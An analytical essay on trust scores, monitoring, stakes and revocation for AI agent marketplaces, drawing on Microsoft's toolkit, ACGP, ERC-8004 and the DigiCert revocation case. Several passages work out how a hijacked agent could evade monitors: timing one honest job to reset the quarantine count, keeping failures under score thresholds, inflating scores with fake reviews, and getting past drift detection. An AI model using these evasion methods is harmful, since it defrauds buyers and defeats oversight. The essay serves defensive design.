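In Microsoft's *Tutorial 17 — Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring*, a successful job counts towards both compliance and quality, but a failed job lowers only quality. The reason given is that an agent can do poor work without breaking any rules.

If every aspect starts halfway and the total is their weighted sum, P has full marks for compliance and quality after 500 clean jobs, and a score of 725. When the hijacker starts failing every job, quality falls towards zero and the score settles at 525. A buyer who requires 700 stops hiring P after two failures, but one who requires 500 never stops. Failed jobs alone can't bring the score near 300. A separate part of the toolkit can deduct up to 100 points for a single serious incident, but someone or something has to recognise the incident first.

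Quarantine works independently of the score. The defaults in Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025), an earlier draft, isolate an agent after 20 consecutive failed tool calls, more than 100 calls in a minute, or ten attempts to use a capability it lacks. Quarantine ends after 15 minutes, and the agent's counts of failures and denied attempts reset to zero.

If each of P's bad jobs counted as one failed call, the first quarantine would begin after an hour and $200 in losses. P would then return, fail another 20 jobs and go back into quarantine. This cycle would reduce losses from $200 an hour to $160. But because a success resets the count, the hijacker can avoid quarantine entirely by completing one honest job after every 19 failures, and take $190 an hour. A useless translation may not count as a failure at all, since the tool call that delivered it succeeded.

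The toolkit also looks for sudden changes in what an agent does, which could reveal a hijack or a new model. It compares the actions of the last hour with those of the last 30 days, using a measure called the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

divergence = Σ *p* × ln(*p* / *q*)

*p* is an action's share of recent activity, and *q* is its share of earlier activity. By default, a divergence above 0.5 raises an alert. If P had never sent an email before, emails making up only about 3% of its recent actions would trigger the alert. But if P makes the same calls as before and delivers bad translations, the divergence is zero. The draft has no rule for lowering the score when an owner announces a new model.

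Microsoft's documents give different rules for decay. Under the 2026 draft's default settings, an agent loses two points for every hour since its last good report, down to a minimum of 100. A new agent that finds no work would reach 300 after 100 hours and then lose its credentials. Under Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide*, an idle agent loses nothing for the first seven days and two points a day after that. An agent with P's score can't fall below 500 through idleness. After 30 idle days, P's score would be 100 under the draft and 679 under the guide.

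The guide also has stricter rules for recovery. It limits gains to 50 points a day and requires a person to reinstate an agent after quarantine, whereas the 2025 draft releases the agent automatically. An operator has to test which rules the installed version follows.

### ACGP's trust debt

ACGP, a protocol for supervising agents while they work, counts only problems. According to ACGP's *Trust Debt and Runtime Posture*, which describes the alpha version of release 1.0, every intervention by the supervising system adds to an agent's "trust debt". A flag adds 0.1, a nudge 0.5, an escalation 1, a blocked action 2 and a complete halt 5. Actions that pass without trouble don't change the debt. It shrinks only with time, by 5% an hour by default, which gives a half-life of about 13.5 hours.

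When an agent's debt rises above 3, the system monitors the agent more closely. Above 6, it restricts what the agent may do on its own, and above 10, it starts a formal review of how much supervision the agent needs. Even if the debt falls, the stricter treatment can't end until any required review is finished.

This prevents a hijacker from reducing the debt by doing easy, honest jobs, but he can still wait for it to fall. A debt of 10 falls to 3 in less than 24 hours. An agent whose debt never crosses 10 may not face a formal review, so it could repeat smaller violations and let the debt from each one fade.

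The debt also isn't adjusted for how much work an agent does. If the system blocks 1% of P's jobs, P's debt settles at around 8 and P stays restricted. An agent that attempts one job a day and has every one blocked never gets above 2.9, which is below the first threshold. Dividing the debt by the number of jobs would fix this, but it would also let agents dilute their violations with trivial work.

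An earlier ACGP specification removes 5% of an agent's debt every 24 hours, whereas the alpha version removes 5% every hour. Under the earlier specification, the debt from one halt takes ten days to fall from 5 to 3, instead of ten hours. More complex rules for decay and recovery are still a draft preview for version 1.1. ACGP's core specification is clearer than Microsoft's about changed models, because it requires a new risk assessment whenever an agent's capabilities change.

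Neither design appears to have a published evaluation of its effectiveness. Microsoft's project has more than 9,500 software tests, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents*, and ACGP has a conformance suite. Such tests can show that a program follows its specification, but not how many hijacked agents the default settings would catch or how many honest ones they would restrict.

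### Who controls the score

In both systems the operator can change the defaults, and a change can suddenly alter an agent's standing. Suppose P fails 22 jobs and then does 30 properly. Its beta score is 0.85 with a factor of 0.99, 0.88 with a factor of 0.9, and 0.96 without decay. All three scores are calculated correctly from the same reports, but a buyer who requires 0.9 would hire P only if the system didn't use decay. A relying party therefore needs to know which settings produced a score and when they last changed.

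In Hood's draft, the issuer signs the score together with the time of calculation, so nobody can alter the score or make an old one look new. The draft deliberately leaves the formula to the issuer, by analogy with credit bureaus, whose formulas are trade secrets. It recommends that issuers publish their method but doesn't require it. If an issuer doesn't, a buyer can prove who issued a score but can't find out how it was calculated.

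Outsiders can check the calculation only if they have the formula, the settings and the dated reports. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026), a preprint from the company MolTrust, proposes a similar check for admission rules. Its protocol would let anyone use records anchored on a blockchain to recompute whether a marketplace had followed its published rules. Kroehl acknowledges that one organisation still runs the registry that calculates the agents' trust scores.

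Recomputing a score doesn't show that the reports behind it are true. Anyone could compute an exact score from the suspicious reviews that Xiong and colleagues found on public blockchains. An attacker can also use an open formula to work out exactly how many jobs P can fail before its score drops too low. But if the formula were secret, a patient attacker could still learn the rough number by experiment, and an honest owner couldn't show that the issuer had made a mistake.

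Neither Microsoft's guide nor ACGP's page on trust debt gives an agent's owner a procedure for disputing a false report, a miscalculation, or blame for something another agent did. Microsoft's guide does call for a manual review within 24 hours when an agent's score falls below 500, and for a log of every score change with the reason, which would at least give the owner something to challenge. Hood says credit bureaus already resolve disputes and could extend this to agents. The speed of a dispute matters as much as the procedure. If a false report has a half-life of three days and the dispute takes two weeks, the report will have lost 96% of its weight before anyone corrects it, and the owner will already have lost work because of it.

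### One issuer or many calculations

The best argument for a single issuer is that it sees everyone's reports. Suppose 20 buyers share P's jobs equally, and each keeps a private score with a factor of 0.99. Each has seen 25 clean jobs before the hijack and needs five failures before its score for P falls below 0.8. Together they lose 100 jobs, or $1,000. If they pooled their reports, they would lose 22 jobs, or $220. A single issuer also gives owners one place to complain, and it can look for patterns that no individual buyer would notice.

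But an error or a break-in at that issuer affects everyone. Hood accepts that a compromised issuer can give any score to any agent under its authority and that the protocol can't prevent this. The draft suggests comparing several issuers and recording scores in public logs. An issuer that earns fees from the agents it rates would also have a reason to choose a forgiving rate of decay.

Relying parties that calculate their own scores can choose a rate that suits their risks. A bank could give failures ten times the weight of successes and accept that it will turn away some honest agents, while someone who wants a recipe translated could weight them equally. An attacker would then face many thresholds instead of one.

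Buyers can do this and still pool evidence if they share signed reports and each apply their own formula. That keeps the early warning and leaves no single party in charge of the rate. ERC-8004 already makes this possible. However, sharing reports makes customers' dealings visible to others, and every buyer has to decide which reports to believe. Few people would do that work before a $10 job, so most small buyers would probably still use somebody else's score.

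## Fake feedback and fresh identities

Decay works only if the reports behind a score are honest. If a hijacker can post his own praise for P, P's score may never fall, however quickly old evidence fades. And if P's owner can drop a punished identity and register a new one, a low score or a revocation does him little harm. Posting fake praise and registering new identities are both cheap on the public ERC-8004 registries.

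### What ERC-8004 accepts as feedback

ERC-8004 has three registries, one of which, the reputation registry, holds the feedback. Each record contains a number, two free-text tags that describe what the number measures, and an optional link to a file with evidence.

The reputation contract rejects feedback from the agent's own owner or authorised operators. Anyone else can rate the agent without having hired it, so an owner can praise their own agent from a second wallet. In the first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), an agent authorised a client to leave feedback when it accepted the client's job. This would have shut out strangers, but an owner could still have hired their own agent from another wallet. According to Xiong and colleagues, the contract now in use does not require this authorisation.

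The numbers are also hard to compare. On Ethereum, some reviewers using the tag "review" rate out of 5 and others out of 100. On Base, 764 records have values above 100, nearly all revenue figures. The contract can calculate a plain average for any reviewers the caller chooses, but an average of star ratings and dollar amounts is meaningless.

A plain average is also easy to move. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, one new rating of

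(*n* + 1) × τ − *n* × *m*

brings the average to any target τ. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. The contract accepts such a number.

Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 stops this attack, but an attacker can still send several top ratings. An agent with ten ratings averaging 85 needs five ratings of 100 to reach 90. Among the agents that Xiong and colleagues examined, the median agent needed only one. The median of an agent's ratings is harder to move than the average, because an attacker needs about half of all the ratings to control it, but that takes only a few ratings when the agent has just two or three.

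### The measurement on three blockchains

Xiong and colleagues collected the registry records on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, along with the linked files, the transaction costs and the payments made through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for web services.

To find coordinated reviewers, they traced who first funded each reviewer's wallet and flagged reviewers whose wallets led back to a shared source. If wallet A first funded B, and B first funded C, B and C belong to the same group.

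| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Records with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once it is removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
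| Median cost of posting one record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

A review without a proof isn't necessarily fake, since the reviewer may not have bothered to attach one. The researchers therefore checked whether reviewers on Base had ever sent anyone the kind of payment x402 uses. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback. Some of the others may have paid another way or rated a free service, but it is unlikely that most were paying customers.

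The flagging method is less certain. It could wrongly group strangers who withdraw their first coins from the same exchange, or new users whose wallets each receive a few cents from the same platform. The method excludes smart contracts as funding sources, but its description doesn't mention excluding exchange wallets and gives no error rate. An attacker can also avoid the flag by funding each wallet from a different source.

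The feedback itself supports the claim that reviewers coordinated, at least in the largest groups. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 records about 312 agents, almost three quarters of all feedback on that chain. They gave a score of 70 in 73% of those records. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction.

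Coordinated feedback can lower an agent's score as well as raise it. Among agents that also had unflagged reviews, removing the flagged ones lowered scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but raised them by a median of 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Some of the coordinated groups could be attacking rivals, and others could be automated services that test agents from many wallets.

On Base, the method flagged 92.6% of records with a proof of payment, the same share as for records with no evidence. Most of these proofs refer to real transfers into an escrow account that many agents share. The contract doesn't check payment details, so reviewers may have copied them from other people's payments. Coordinated groups may also have paid for real jobs, or the method may have flagged genuine customers. The data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, so the shares in the table are better read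 as estimates of shared funding than of fraud.

### What fake praise does to decay

Suppose a marketplace calculates P's beta score from this kind of feedback, with a forgetting factor of 0.99. If the hijacker posts five fake good reports for every job he ruins, P's score stays above 0.8 indefinitely. At P's pace, he needs 100 fake reports an hour, which cost 27 cents on Base, while he takes $200 an hour from buyers. Faster forgetting doesn't help, because the fake reports are as recent as the real ones.

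So far there is little money to steal. On Base, agents with at least one payment traceable to them had received a median of $0.70 and a mean of $16.74. But even the median was 259 times the cost of posting one report.

Xiong and colleagues recommend tying every report to a verified payment, limiting how much one reviewer or funding source can influence a score, and making influence more expensive when more money is at stake. The registry currently has no limit on repeat reviews, and one reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times. A network can also limit the total trust it passes to a group of identities, regardless of the group's size.

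Requiring payment would help less than it seems to, because a dishonest owner who hires his own agent gets the money back, minus fees. If the marketplace keeps 5%, a fake $10 sale costs him 50 cents. P's owner makes an extra $6 each time he delivers rubbish, so he could buy five fake reviews for $2.50 and still gain $3.50. To make this unprofitable, the marketplace would have to keep more than 12% of each sale, and honest agents would pay that fee too.

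### False accusations

A competitor can use the same tools to damage an honest agent's reputation. With a forgetting factor of 0.99, 22 false reports of failure lower P's score from 0.990 to below 0.8. Posting all 22 on Base costs about six cents, and P could lose $200 an hour in sales.

Some of the defences against bad agents make this attack easier. Decay cuts the number of false reports the competitor needs from 125 to 22. Counting each failure as five bad jobs cuts it further to five, and counting each as ten cuts it to three. A designer who gives failures more weight to stop the on-off attack therefore also needs better evidence that each failure happened.

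A payment requirement is much more useful here. To post 22 complaints, the competitor would have to buy 22 jobs for $220, and P's owner would keep the money. The competitor could still lie about the quality of the work, so someone has to be able to compare the translation with the complaint.

Under ERC-8004, an accused agent can post a reply, but only the reviewer can withdraw a report. P could recover with three good jobs once the attack stopped, but it won't get those jobs if every buyer requires a score of at least 0.8. The damage from a false accusation can therefore last much longer than expected from the decay rate.

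### Bad news that nobody passes on

Scores can also be too high because unhappy customers say nothing. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) reports that in eBay's early years, its founder had to urge users to leave negative feedback when it was deserved. Users apparently feared getting negative feedback in return. After a mix-up, one buyer received a cheque for more than he had paid and a request not to post a complaint.

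AI agents may complain too rarely, even though they have no obvious reason to be embarrassed about it. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) built RepuNet, a system in which language-model agents judge one another, gossip, and decide whom to deal with again. They ran each of three scenarios five times with 20 agents based on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

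In one scenario, the agents decided whether to join an energy-saving programme that benefits everyone but is inconvenient for each participant. After a conversation, they could gossip about the other agent if they were satisfied or dissatisfied with it. A program that classifies the tone of short texts rated about 90% of the gossip as positive. Ren and colleagues conclude that these agents, unlike people, prefer to share good news.

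That may go too far. About 85% of the agents were taking part in the programme by the last rounds, so there may have been little bad conduct to report. A fair test would compare how often agents report good conduct when they experience it with how often they report bad conduct when they experience it.

Gossip also made little difference to cooperation. In the last five rounds, the cooperation rates in the three scenarios were 93%, 85% and 98% with the full system, and 90%, 81% and 96% without gossip. When the agents could gossip but kept no reputations, the rates fell to 46%, 29% and 26%. Agents in a group of 20 meet often enough to learn from their own experience, but a buyer choosing among thousands of strangers has to rely much more on what others report.

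For P, the damage depends on what dissatisfied buyers do. If half of them report the failure and the rest stay silent, the score falls below 0.8 after 44 bad jobs instead of 22, and buyers lose $440. If only one in ten reports it, buyers lose $2,200. If the other nine leave a good rating, the score settles near 0.89 and the hijacker can continue indefinitely.

### Why newcomers pay for cheap names

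Even perfect reporting does little if an agent can return under a new name. Suppose P fails 100 jobs in a row. With a forgetting factor of 0.99, it then needs 118 good jobs to get back to a score of 0.8, but only four under a new name. This identity reset, also known as whitewashing, limits how severe any reputational punishment can be, because an owner can escape any score worse than a newcomer's if new identities are free.

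Friedman and Resnick studied this problem in a game with a large population. In each round, players meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. A player who cheats a cooperative partner gets 2, and the partner loses 1. Some players leave after every round and new ones replace them. Everyone can see the history attached to each name, but nobody can tell a real newcomer from an old player with a new name.

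If players can't change their names, they can sustain full cooperation by cooperating with newcomers and well-behaved veterans and cheating anyone who broke this rule in the previous round. Free name changes break this arrangement because a player can cheat, collect a payoff of 2 instead of 1, and return as a newcomer whom everyone treats well.

The remedy is for veterans to cheat newcomers and for newcomers to put up with it. A player who changes names then gets −1 instead of 1 the next time he meets a veteran. This loss of 2 outweighs the gain of 1 from cheating, provided the player is likely enough to stay for another round. Friedman and Resnick call this arrangement paying dues.

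In theory, players could treat newcomers more gently by trusting them until someone cheats, and then never trusting anyone again. The threat keeps all players honest, but a single mistake or malicious player destroys cooperation for good. Friedman and Resnick prove that when the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement can produce substantially more cooperation than dues. Honest newcomers have to accept worse treatment because any newcomer could be a cheat with a new identity.

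This loss is larger when there are many newcomers, and software agents can arrive by the thousand. Newcomers' dues could be low prices, small jobs or closer checks, but they work only if a punished owner can't avoid them. Under ERC-8004, the owner could buy a well-rated identity, because the tokens are transferable, or fake a record. Four fake good reports, enough to bring a new agent to a score of 0.8, cost about one cent on Base.

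An entry fee is an alternative to dues. If P's owner cheats on 22 jobs before P's score falls below 0.8, he makes an extra $132, so a fee of $132 for each new identity would cancel the gain. An honest agent that earns $4 a job would recover the fee after 33 jobs, less than two hours' work at P's pace. An agent with one job a week would need nearly eight months. As Friedman and Resnick point out, entry fees let people trust newcomers but exclude participants who expect to earn little.

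"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" favors once-in-a-lifetime identifiers. A certificate provider checks who a person is and issues one pseudonym for each marketplace or community. Other users don't learn the person's real name, but the person can't get a second pseudonym there. For AI agents, the certificate would have to belong to the owner and cover all of the owner's agents, since otherwise the owner could create another copy with a new identity. Someone would still have to verify the owners, and a banned owner might pay someone else to register. An owner whose agent was hijacked would also need a way to restore their reputation, because they couldn't get a new pseudonym.

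### When a good reputation tempts the owner

A reset is worthwhile only if the agent gains more from the theft than it would have earned with its old reputation. Gatta and colleagues model this choice. An agent has a score *F* and a maturity *M*, which measures how much recent evidence supports the score. Both range from 0 to 1, and together they determine *v*(*F*, *M*), the value of the business that buyers entrust to the agent in one period. An agent with a high score but almost no evidence gets little business, as does an agent with a long record of bad work.

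In each period, the owner can work honestly or steal part of the value entrusted to him. If he works honestly, he earns a fee and chooses how much to spend on quality, which affects the agent's later score. If he steals, he continues from a worse position, which in the main version of the model is a new identity with almost no reputation.

A better reputation raises both the amount he can steal today and the future fees he loses by stealing. As before, θ is the share of the business he can steal and *f* the share he can earn as a fee. Let β be what a dollar earned next period is worth to him today. If the agent's reputation stays about the same from one period to the next, an extra dollar of business is worth θ to a thief, once, and to an honest owner it is worth

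*f* + β*f* + β²*f* + … = *f* / (1 − β)

A better reputation makes theft more tempting when θ is above this threshold and less tempting when θ is below it. With θ = 0.5 and *f* = 0.05, the two are equal at β = 0.9. An owner with β = 0.95 values the future fees at $1 and the theft at 50 cents. An owner with β = 0.8 values the same fees at 25 cents, so he becomes more dangerous as his agent's reputation improves.

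β is close to 1 for an owner who plans to stay in business for years, especially if customers arrive often, and much lower for one who is about to close down.

### How large a stake has to be

A marketplace can make theft less attractive by requiring a stake, a deposit that the agent loses if it is found to have misbehaved. In the model, the stake is a share κS of the business the agent handles. Locking up the money costs the owner a share *a* of the stake each period, because he could have used it elsewhere. Returning after a theft costs him κR, and doing the work properly costs *c*. The payoffs for the current period are then

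theft: (θ − κS) × *v* − κR

honest work: *f* × *v* − *a* × κS × *v* − *c*

Leaving out *c* for the moment, theft pays better by

[θ − *f* − κS × (1 − *a*)] × *v* − κR

While the part in square brackets is positive, this difference grows with *v*, so the temptation is greatest for an agent with a perfect score and full maturity, whose business is *v*(1,1). Setting the difference to zero there gives the smallest stake that removes the immediate gain:

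κS = [θ − *f* − κR / *v*(1,1)] / (1 − *a*)

With θ = 0.5, *f* = 0.05, *a* = 0.02 and a return cost of 2% of *v*(1,1), the stake is 0.43 / 0.98, or about 44% of the business handled. P handles $200 an hour, so its stake is about $88 if a theft is always discovered within an hour. If discovery takes five hours, the thief has handled five times as much business, and the stake has to be about $440.

Gatta and colleagues call this threshold myopic because it compares only one period. It leaves out the cost of doing the work properly, which a thief saves. If that cost is 3% of the business, the required stake rises to 47%. It also leaves out future income, which usually matters more.

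To include future income, suppose again that the agent's reputation hardly changes while it works honestly. Let *v*₀ be the business a new identity gets. If the owner would work honestly after one theft, stealing pays when

(θ − κS) × *v* − κR + β × (*f* − *a* × κS) × *v*₀ / (1 − β)

is greater than

(*f* − *a* × κS) × *v* / (1 − β)

The table shows the smallest stake that prevents theft at full reputation, using the same numbers as before and assuming that a new identity gets 1% of the old one's business.

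| What $1 next period is worth to the owner today | Stake needed, as a share of business |
|---|---|
| $0 | 44% |
| $0.50 | 40% |
| $0.80 | 26% |
| $0.90 | none |

An owner who cares enough about later income needs no stake, because losing the reputation is punishment enough, but this depends on *v*₀ being small. If a thief can restore his business immediately with fake reviews, *v*₀ equals *v*, the future income on both sides cancels, and the stake has to be 44% again, however patient he is. Fake feedback therefore also weakens the main deterrent to identity resets.

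### What the full model adds

Gatta and colleagues solved the full model numerically, with θ = 0.7, *f* = 0.06 and a return cost of 5% of the maximum business. They varied the stake, the cost of locking it up and the owner's patience, and measured the share of combinations of score and maturity at which theft would be profitable. Larger stakes generally reduced this share, and so did greater patience.

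In one set of runs, reputation changed very slowly and β was 0.9. With no stake, theft was profitable for agents with good reputations. With a large enough stake, it was not profitable in any state. The largest stake tested was 30% of the business, whereas the one-period formula would have required 61%. When reputation changed faster, the simple pattern no longer held, and a better reputation increased the temptation to steal in some states and reduced it in others.

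They also compared a forced restart with a rule that lets the agent keep its name after a theft and take a bad rating. The forced restart generally deterred theft better, because a single bad rating hardly hurts an established agent. After one failure, P would still have a score of 0.98. A new name becomes the better choice only after many failures. They modelled the two rules separately, but a real owner could choose whichever suited him, so a marketplace would have to remove the old reputation and also make the new one slow to build.

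The model uses no data from real markets and assumes that every theft is punished. If a marketplace could prove only half of thefts and the other costs stayed the same, the one-period stake in the example would rise from 44% to about 90% of the business.

### What stakes cost honest agents

An honest agent has to lock up the same stake as a dishonest one. With a stake of 44% and a locking cost of 2%, it gives up 0.9% of its business each period, which is almost 18% of its income if its fee is 5%. An agent without savings may not be able to post the stake at all, so stakes can exclude honest newcomers much as entry fees do.

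Stakes can also make honest work worse. Gatta and colleagues prove that a higher stake never increases the effort that agents who stay honest put into quality, and may reduce it. When an agent has to lock up more money to serve each new customer, it makes less profit from that customer, so a better score is worth less. Gatta and colleagues recommend the smallest stake that still prevents theft.

If locking up money is expensive enough, a larger stake can make theft more tempting for an agent with a lot of business, because it makes staying honest less profitable. This never turns an honest agent into a thief in the model, which excludes stakes so expensive that they use up the whole fee. A marketplace can reduce the cost of the stake by paying interest on it or accepting assets that have few other uses.

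Somebody also has to decide when an agent loses its stake. If the marketplace took P's deposit automatically whenever the score fell below 0.8, a competitor could cost P $88 with six cents' worth of false reports. A review before the money is taken would prevent this, but the stake would have to stay locked until the review ended so that a thief couldn't withdraw it first.

A stake, like a good reputation, belongs to the owner, so the risk of losing it doesn't restrain a hijacker. It does give the owner a reason to protect the agent, and the marketplace could use it to repay buyers. But in P's case, an $88 stake would cover less than half of what buyers lose in the first hour.

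## Revoking trust with a grace period

Losing a stake doesn't stop a hijacker, and a falling score stops him only with buyers who require a minimum score. To stop P completely, someone has to revoke it, either immediately or after a grace period. A grace period helps honest owners and customers, but each hour of it can cost buyers another $200 if P is hijacked.

### From registration to retirement

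*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review preprint that draws on 89 sources, describes four states for an agent: registered, active, suspended and retired. A registered agent has an entry that names its owner, its operator and the tools it may use. It becomes active when it receives the authority to work. A suspended agent keeps its entry but can't use its authority. It may become active again, unlike a retired agent.

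Their triggers for revocation include a finished task, a cancelled workflow, a change of model or prompt, poisoned memory, a leaked credential, unusual patterns of calls and a detected injection. These need different responses. An agent that has finished its task can retire immediately. Unusual calls might come from a hijacker or from a new customer with odd requests, so it makes sense to suspend the agent until someone has reviewed them.

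An agent can also gain tools without any change to its code. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an agent that is approved to read a calendar and later gains access to email or payments. They recommend a new approval whenever an agent gains a tool, a tool's description changes, or the agent starts delegating to others.

Surapani and colleagues want to keep the records of retired agents so that auditors can later establish who did what. Deleting the records would also weaken a reputation system, because an owner could then register the same agent again with a newcomer's score.

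A marketplace could divide the decisions like this:

| Change of state | Typical reason | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Registered to active | The owner's identity and the agent's tools pass a check | The marketplace |
| Active to suspended | A leaked key, a suspected hijack, a burst of failures | An automatic monitor, the marketplace or the owner |
| Suspended to active | Someone has found and removed the cause, or the accusation was false | A person who didn't order the suspension |
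| Active or suspended to retired | The task is over, the owner closes down, or the misconduct is proven and serious | The owner, or the marketplace after a review |

A monitor can suspend an agent without waiting for a person because a mistaken suspension is easy to reverse. A person should decide whether to remove an agent permanently for misconduct.

### What the extra time is for

People use grace periods for three purposes, and each needs a different kind of delay.

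The owner of an accused agent may need time to answer. If a competitor has posted 22 false reports about P, its owner can look up the jobs and show that the translations were good. But P doesn't have to keep working in the meantime.

Customers may need time to find a replacement. A law firm that sends 40 contracts a day to P can't switch to another translator in five minutes, and it may want to get back half-finished documents and a glossary. A grace period helps these customers only if P can still do something for them during it.

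If the owner is only changing P's keys and nobody suspects P of anything, P can keep its full authority while buyers accept both the old key and the new one. The overlap needs to last only until every buyer has the new key. If buyers fetch keys every hour, two hours should be enough, and a week would give a thief more time to steal and use the old key.

### Why a stolen key warrants no grace

If a thief has P's key, buyers can't tell the thief's messages from the owner's, so they can't safely accept anything signed with it. The owner can explain what happened without that key. Letting the old and new keys overlap would be even worse, because the thief could use the old key to approve a new one of his own. The marketplace should therefore reject the stolen key at once and confirm its replacement some other way, for example with a recovery key that the owner keeps offline.

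New keys won't help if an attacker has hijacked P through planted instructions. Once the marketplace is sure of the hijack, it should suspend P itself without notice.

### What notice does to a hostile agent

The main objection to a grace period is that it gives a hostile agent advance notice of its removal. Suppose P's hijacker has been ruining one job in six to keep the score above 0.8, which costs buyers about $33 an hour. If the marketplace announces that it will remove P tomorrow, the hijacker no longer has a reason to protect the score and can ruin every job, which costs buyers $200 an hour.

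Notice of revocation can also give a previously honest owner a reason to cheat. P does 480 jobs in 24 hours. They earn the owner $1,920 after computing costs if he does them properly, and bring in $4,800 if he delivers rubbish. The announcement takes away the future income that made honesty worthwhile. A stake helps, provided that it stays locked until buyers have checked the last job.

The score still gives some protection during the grace period. Buyers who require a score of 0.8 will leave after 22 failures in a row, which cost them $220. If the hijacker keeps ruining only one job in six, the score stays above 0.8 and these buyers lose $800 over the day. A marketplace that freezes P's score when it announces the revocation loses this protection.

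### Cutting authority first

The usual reply to the objection is to cut most of the agent's authority at once and delay only the final removal. P could lose the right to take new jobs and open new files, but still finish a few current jobs, return documents and answer questions. The table shows the most that buyers could lose on P's jobs during 24 hours of notice if they ignored its score and P kept its usual pace and prices.

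| Authority left to P | Largest loss in 24 hours |
|---|---|
| Full, $200 an hour | $4,800 |
| One tenth, $20 an hour | $480 |
| $100 in total | $100 |
| None | $0 |

With a limit of $100 in total, the loss is the same whether the hijacker uses up his ten jobs in half an hour or spreads them over a week. An hourly limit is weaker because it lets the loss grow with the length of the grace period. The limit also has to cover all buyers together. If each of 20 buyers separately allowed P another $100, they could lose $2,000 between them.

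This protects buyers well but does much less for customers who need the time, because ten translations are little use to someone who was counting on 480. The arrangement suits customers who want to collect their files or finish a document, but those who need uninterrupted service are better off lining up a second translator in advance.

A hijacker can also steal data. P may hold hundreds of confidential contracts, and a hijacker can copy them all in a minute without charging anyone. The marketplace has to cut access to data and payments together, before it tells anyone, because a hijacker who notices the restrictions will use whatever access is left.

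### Choosing the length

Let *p* be the probability that the agent is compromised, or that it will turn bad once it knows of the revocation, and let *d* be the damage it can still do in an hour. Another hour of grace is justified as long as

expected benefit of the hour > *p* × *d*

Suppose *p* is 5% and P keeps its full authority, so that *d* is $200. The expected cost is then $10 an hour. Suppose also that the first hour is worth $40 to P's customers, and that this value halves every four hours as they find other translators. After eight hours it has fallen to $10, so the grace period should end then. If the marketplace cuts P's authority to $20 an hour, the expected cost falls to $1 an hour and the grace period can last 21 hours. If P keeps its full authority and *p* is 25%, the expected cost is $50 an hour, so there should be no grace period.

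When the limit is $100 in total, the number of hours hardly matters. The marketplace only has to decide whether the whole grace period is worth more than *p* × $100, which is $5 when *p* is 5%.

The difficulty is estimating *p*. Competitors can push the estimate up with false reports, and a marketplace that earns fees from P has a reason to keep it low. The estimate will also change as the investigation goes on, so it may be better to grant two hours at a time, renewed if the evidence looks good, than to promise a whole day at the start.

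### Deadlines for web certificates

The longest experience with such deadlines comes from the certificates behind secure websites. Companies called certificate authorities issue them under rules set with browser makers in the CA/Browser Forum. The rules once required revocation within 24 hours for any of 15 problems, even without an immediate threat. The forum's *Ballot SC6 version 3* (2018) extended the deadline for less urgent cases.

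The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* still require a certificate authority to revoke a certificate within 24 hours in five situations. These include evidence that someone has compromised the private key and evidence that the check of who controls the domain was unreliable. In eleven other situations, such as inaccurate information in the certificate, the authority should revoke within 24 hours and must do so within five days.

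These are limits on how long the authority may take. They don't entitle the customer to any notice, and an authority that learns of a stolen key can revoke the certificate within minutes.

The CA/Browser Forum's *TLS BR 2.1.4*, the early 2025 version of its rules, gives the authority 24 hours to investigate a complaint and send preliminary findings to both the customer and the person who complained. When the authority sets a revocation date, it should consider how serious the problem is, what harm the revocation would do, how many complaints it has received, who made them, and the relevant law. The seriousness of the problem is close to *p* × *d*, and the harm from revocation is close to the benefit of waiting. With AI agents, the number of complaints would be a poor guide, since a fake report can cost less than a cent.

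### DigiCert's mass revocation

In July 2024, the certificate authority DigiCert discovered that one of its systems had been leaving out an underscore when it checked whether customers controlled their domains. In *DigiCert*, the company's public report on the flaw, Rowley counts 83,267 affected certificates belonging to 6,807 customers. Because the flaw concerned domain checks, a 24-hour deadline applied, and DigiCert told customers in a public statement that the rules required revocation within that time, "without exception".

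DigiCert notified customers at 22:36 UTC on 29 July. According to a second report, about the delay that followed (Rowley, 2024, *DigiCert*), many customers didn't see the message in time and some took it for phishing. Operators of healthcare systems, telecommunications networks and cloud services warned that they couldn't replace their certificates within a day without serious disruption.

One customer, Alegeus Technologies, which runs employee benefits portals, sued DigiCert in Utah for breach of contract and won a postponement of up to seven days, heise online's *DigiCert* reported. The court granted a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that a judge can issue before hearing the other side. According to the CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with TROs* (2025), the applicant has to show likely irreparable harm, likely success in the case, a balance of hardship in its favour, and a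 benefit to the public.

The order came about three and a half hours before DigiCert's deadline. Within an hour, DigiCert decided to allow up to 120 hours for all the certificates. It meant to give the extra time only to customers in exceptional circumstances, but it hadn't recorded who they were, and customers began claiming exceptions in large numbers. By 1 August its staff could no longer keep up with the claims, so it postponed every revocation until 3 August, except for customers who had already replaced their certificates. It met that date for the web certificates, just under five days after the first notice. By then it had also resolved the dispute with Alegeus.

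A commenter on Rowley's report argued that DigiCert could have avoided the affair by revoking first and telling customers afterwards. That would have left Alegeus no time to block the revocation. But services that people depended on, including healthcare, would have gone down without warning, and Alegeus could still have sued for damages.

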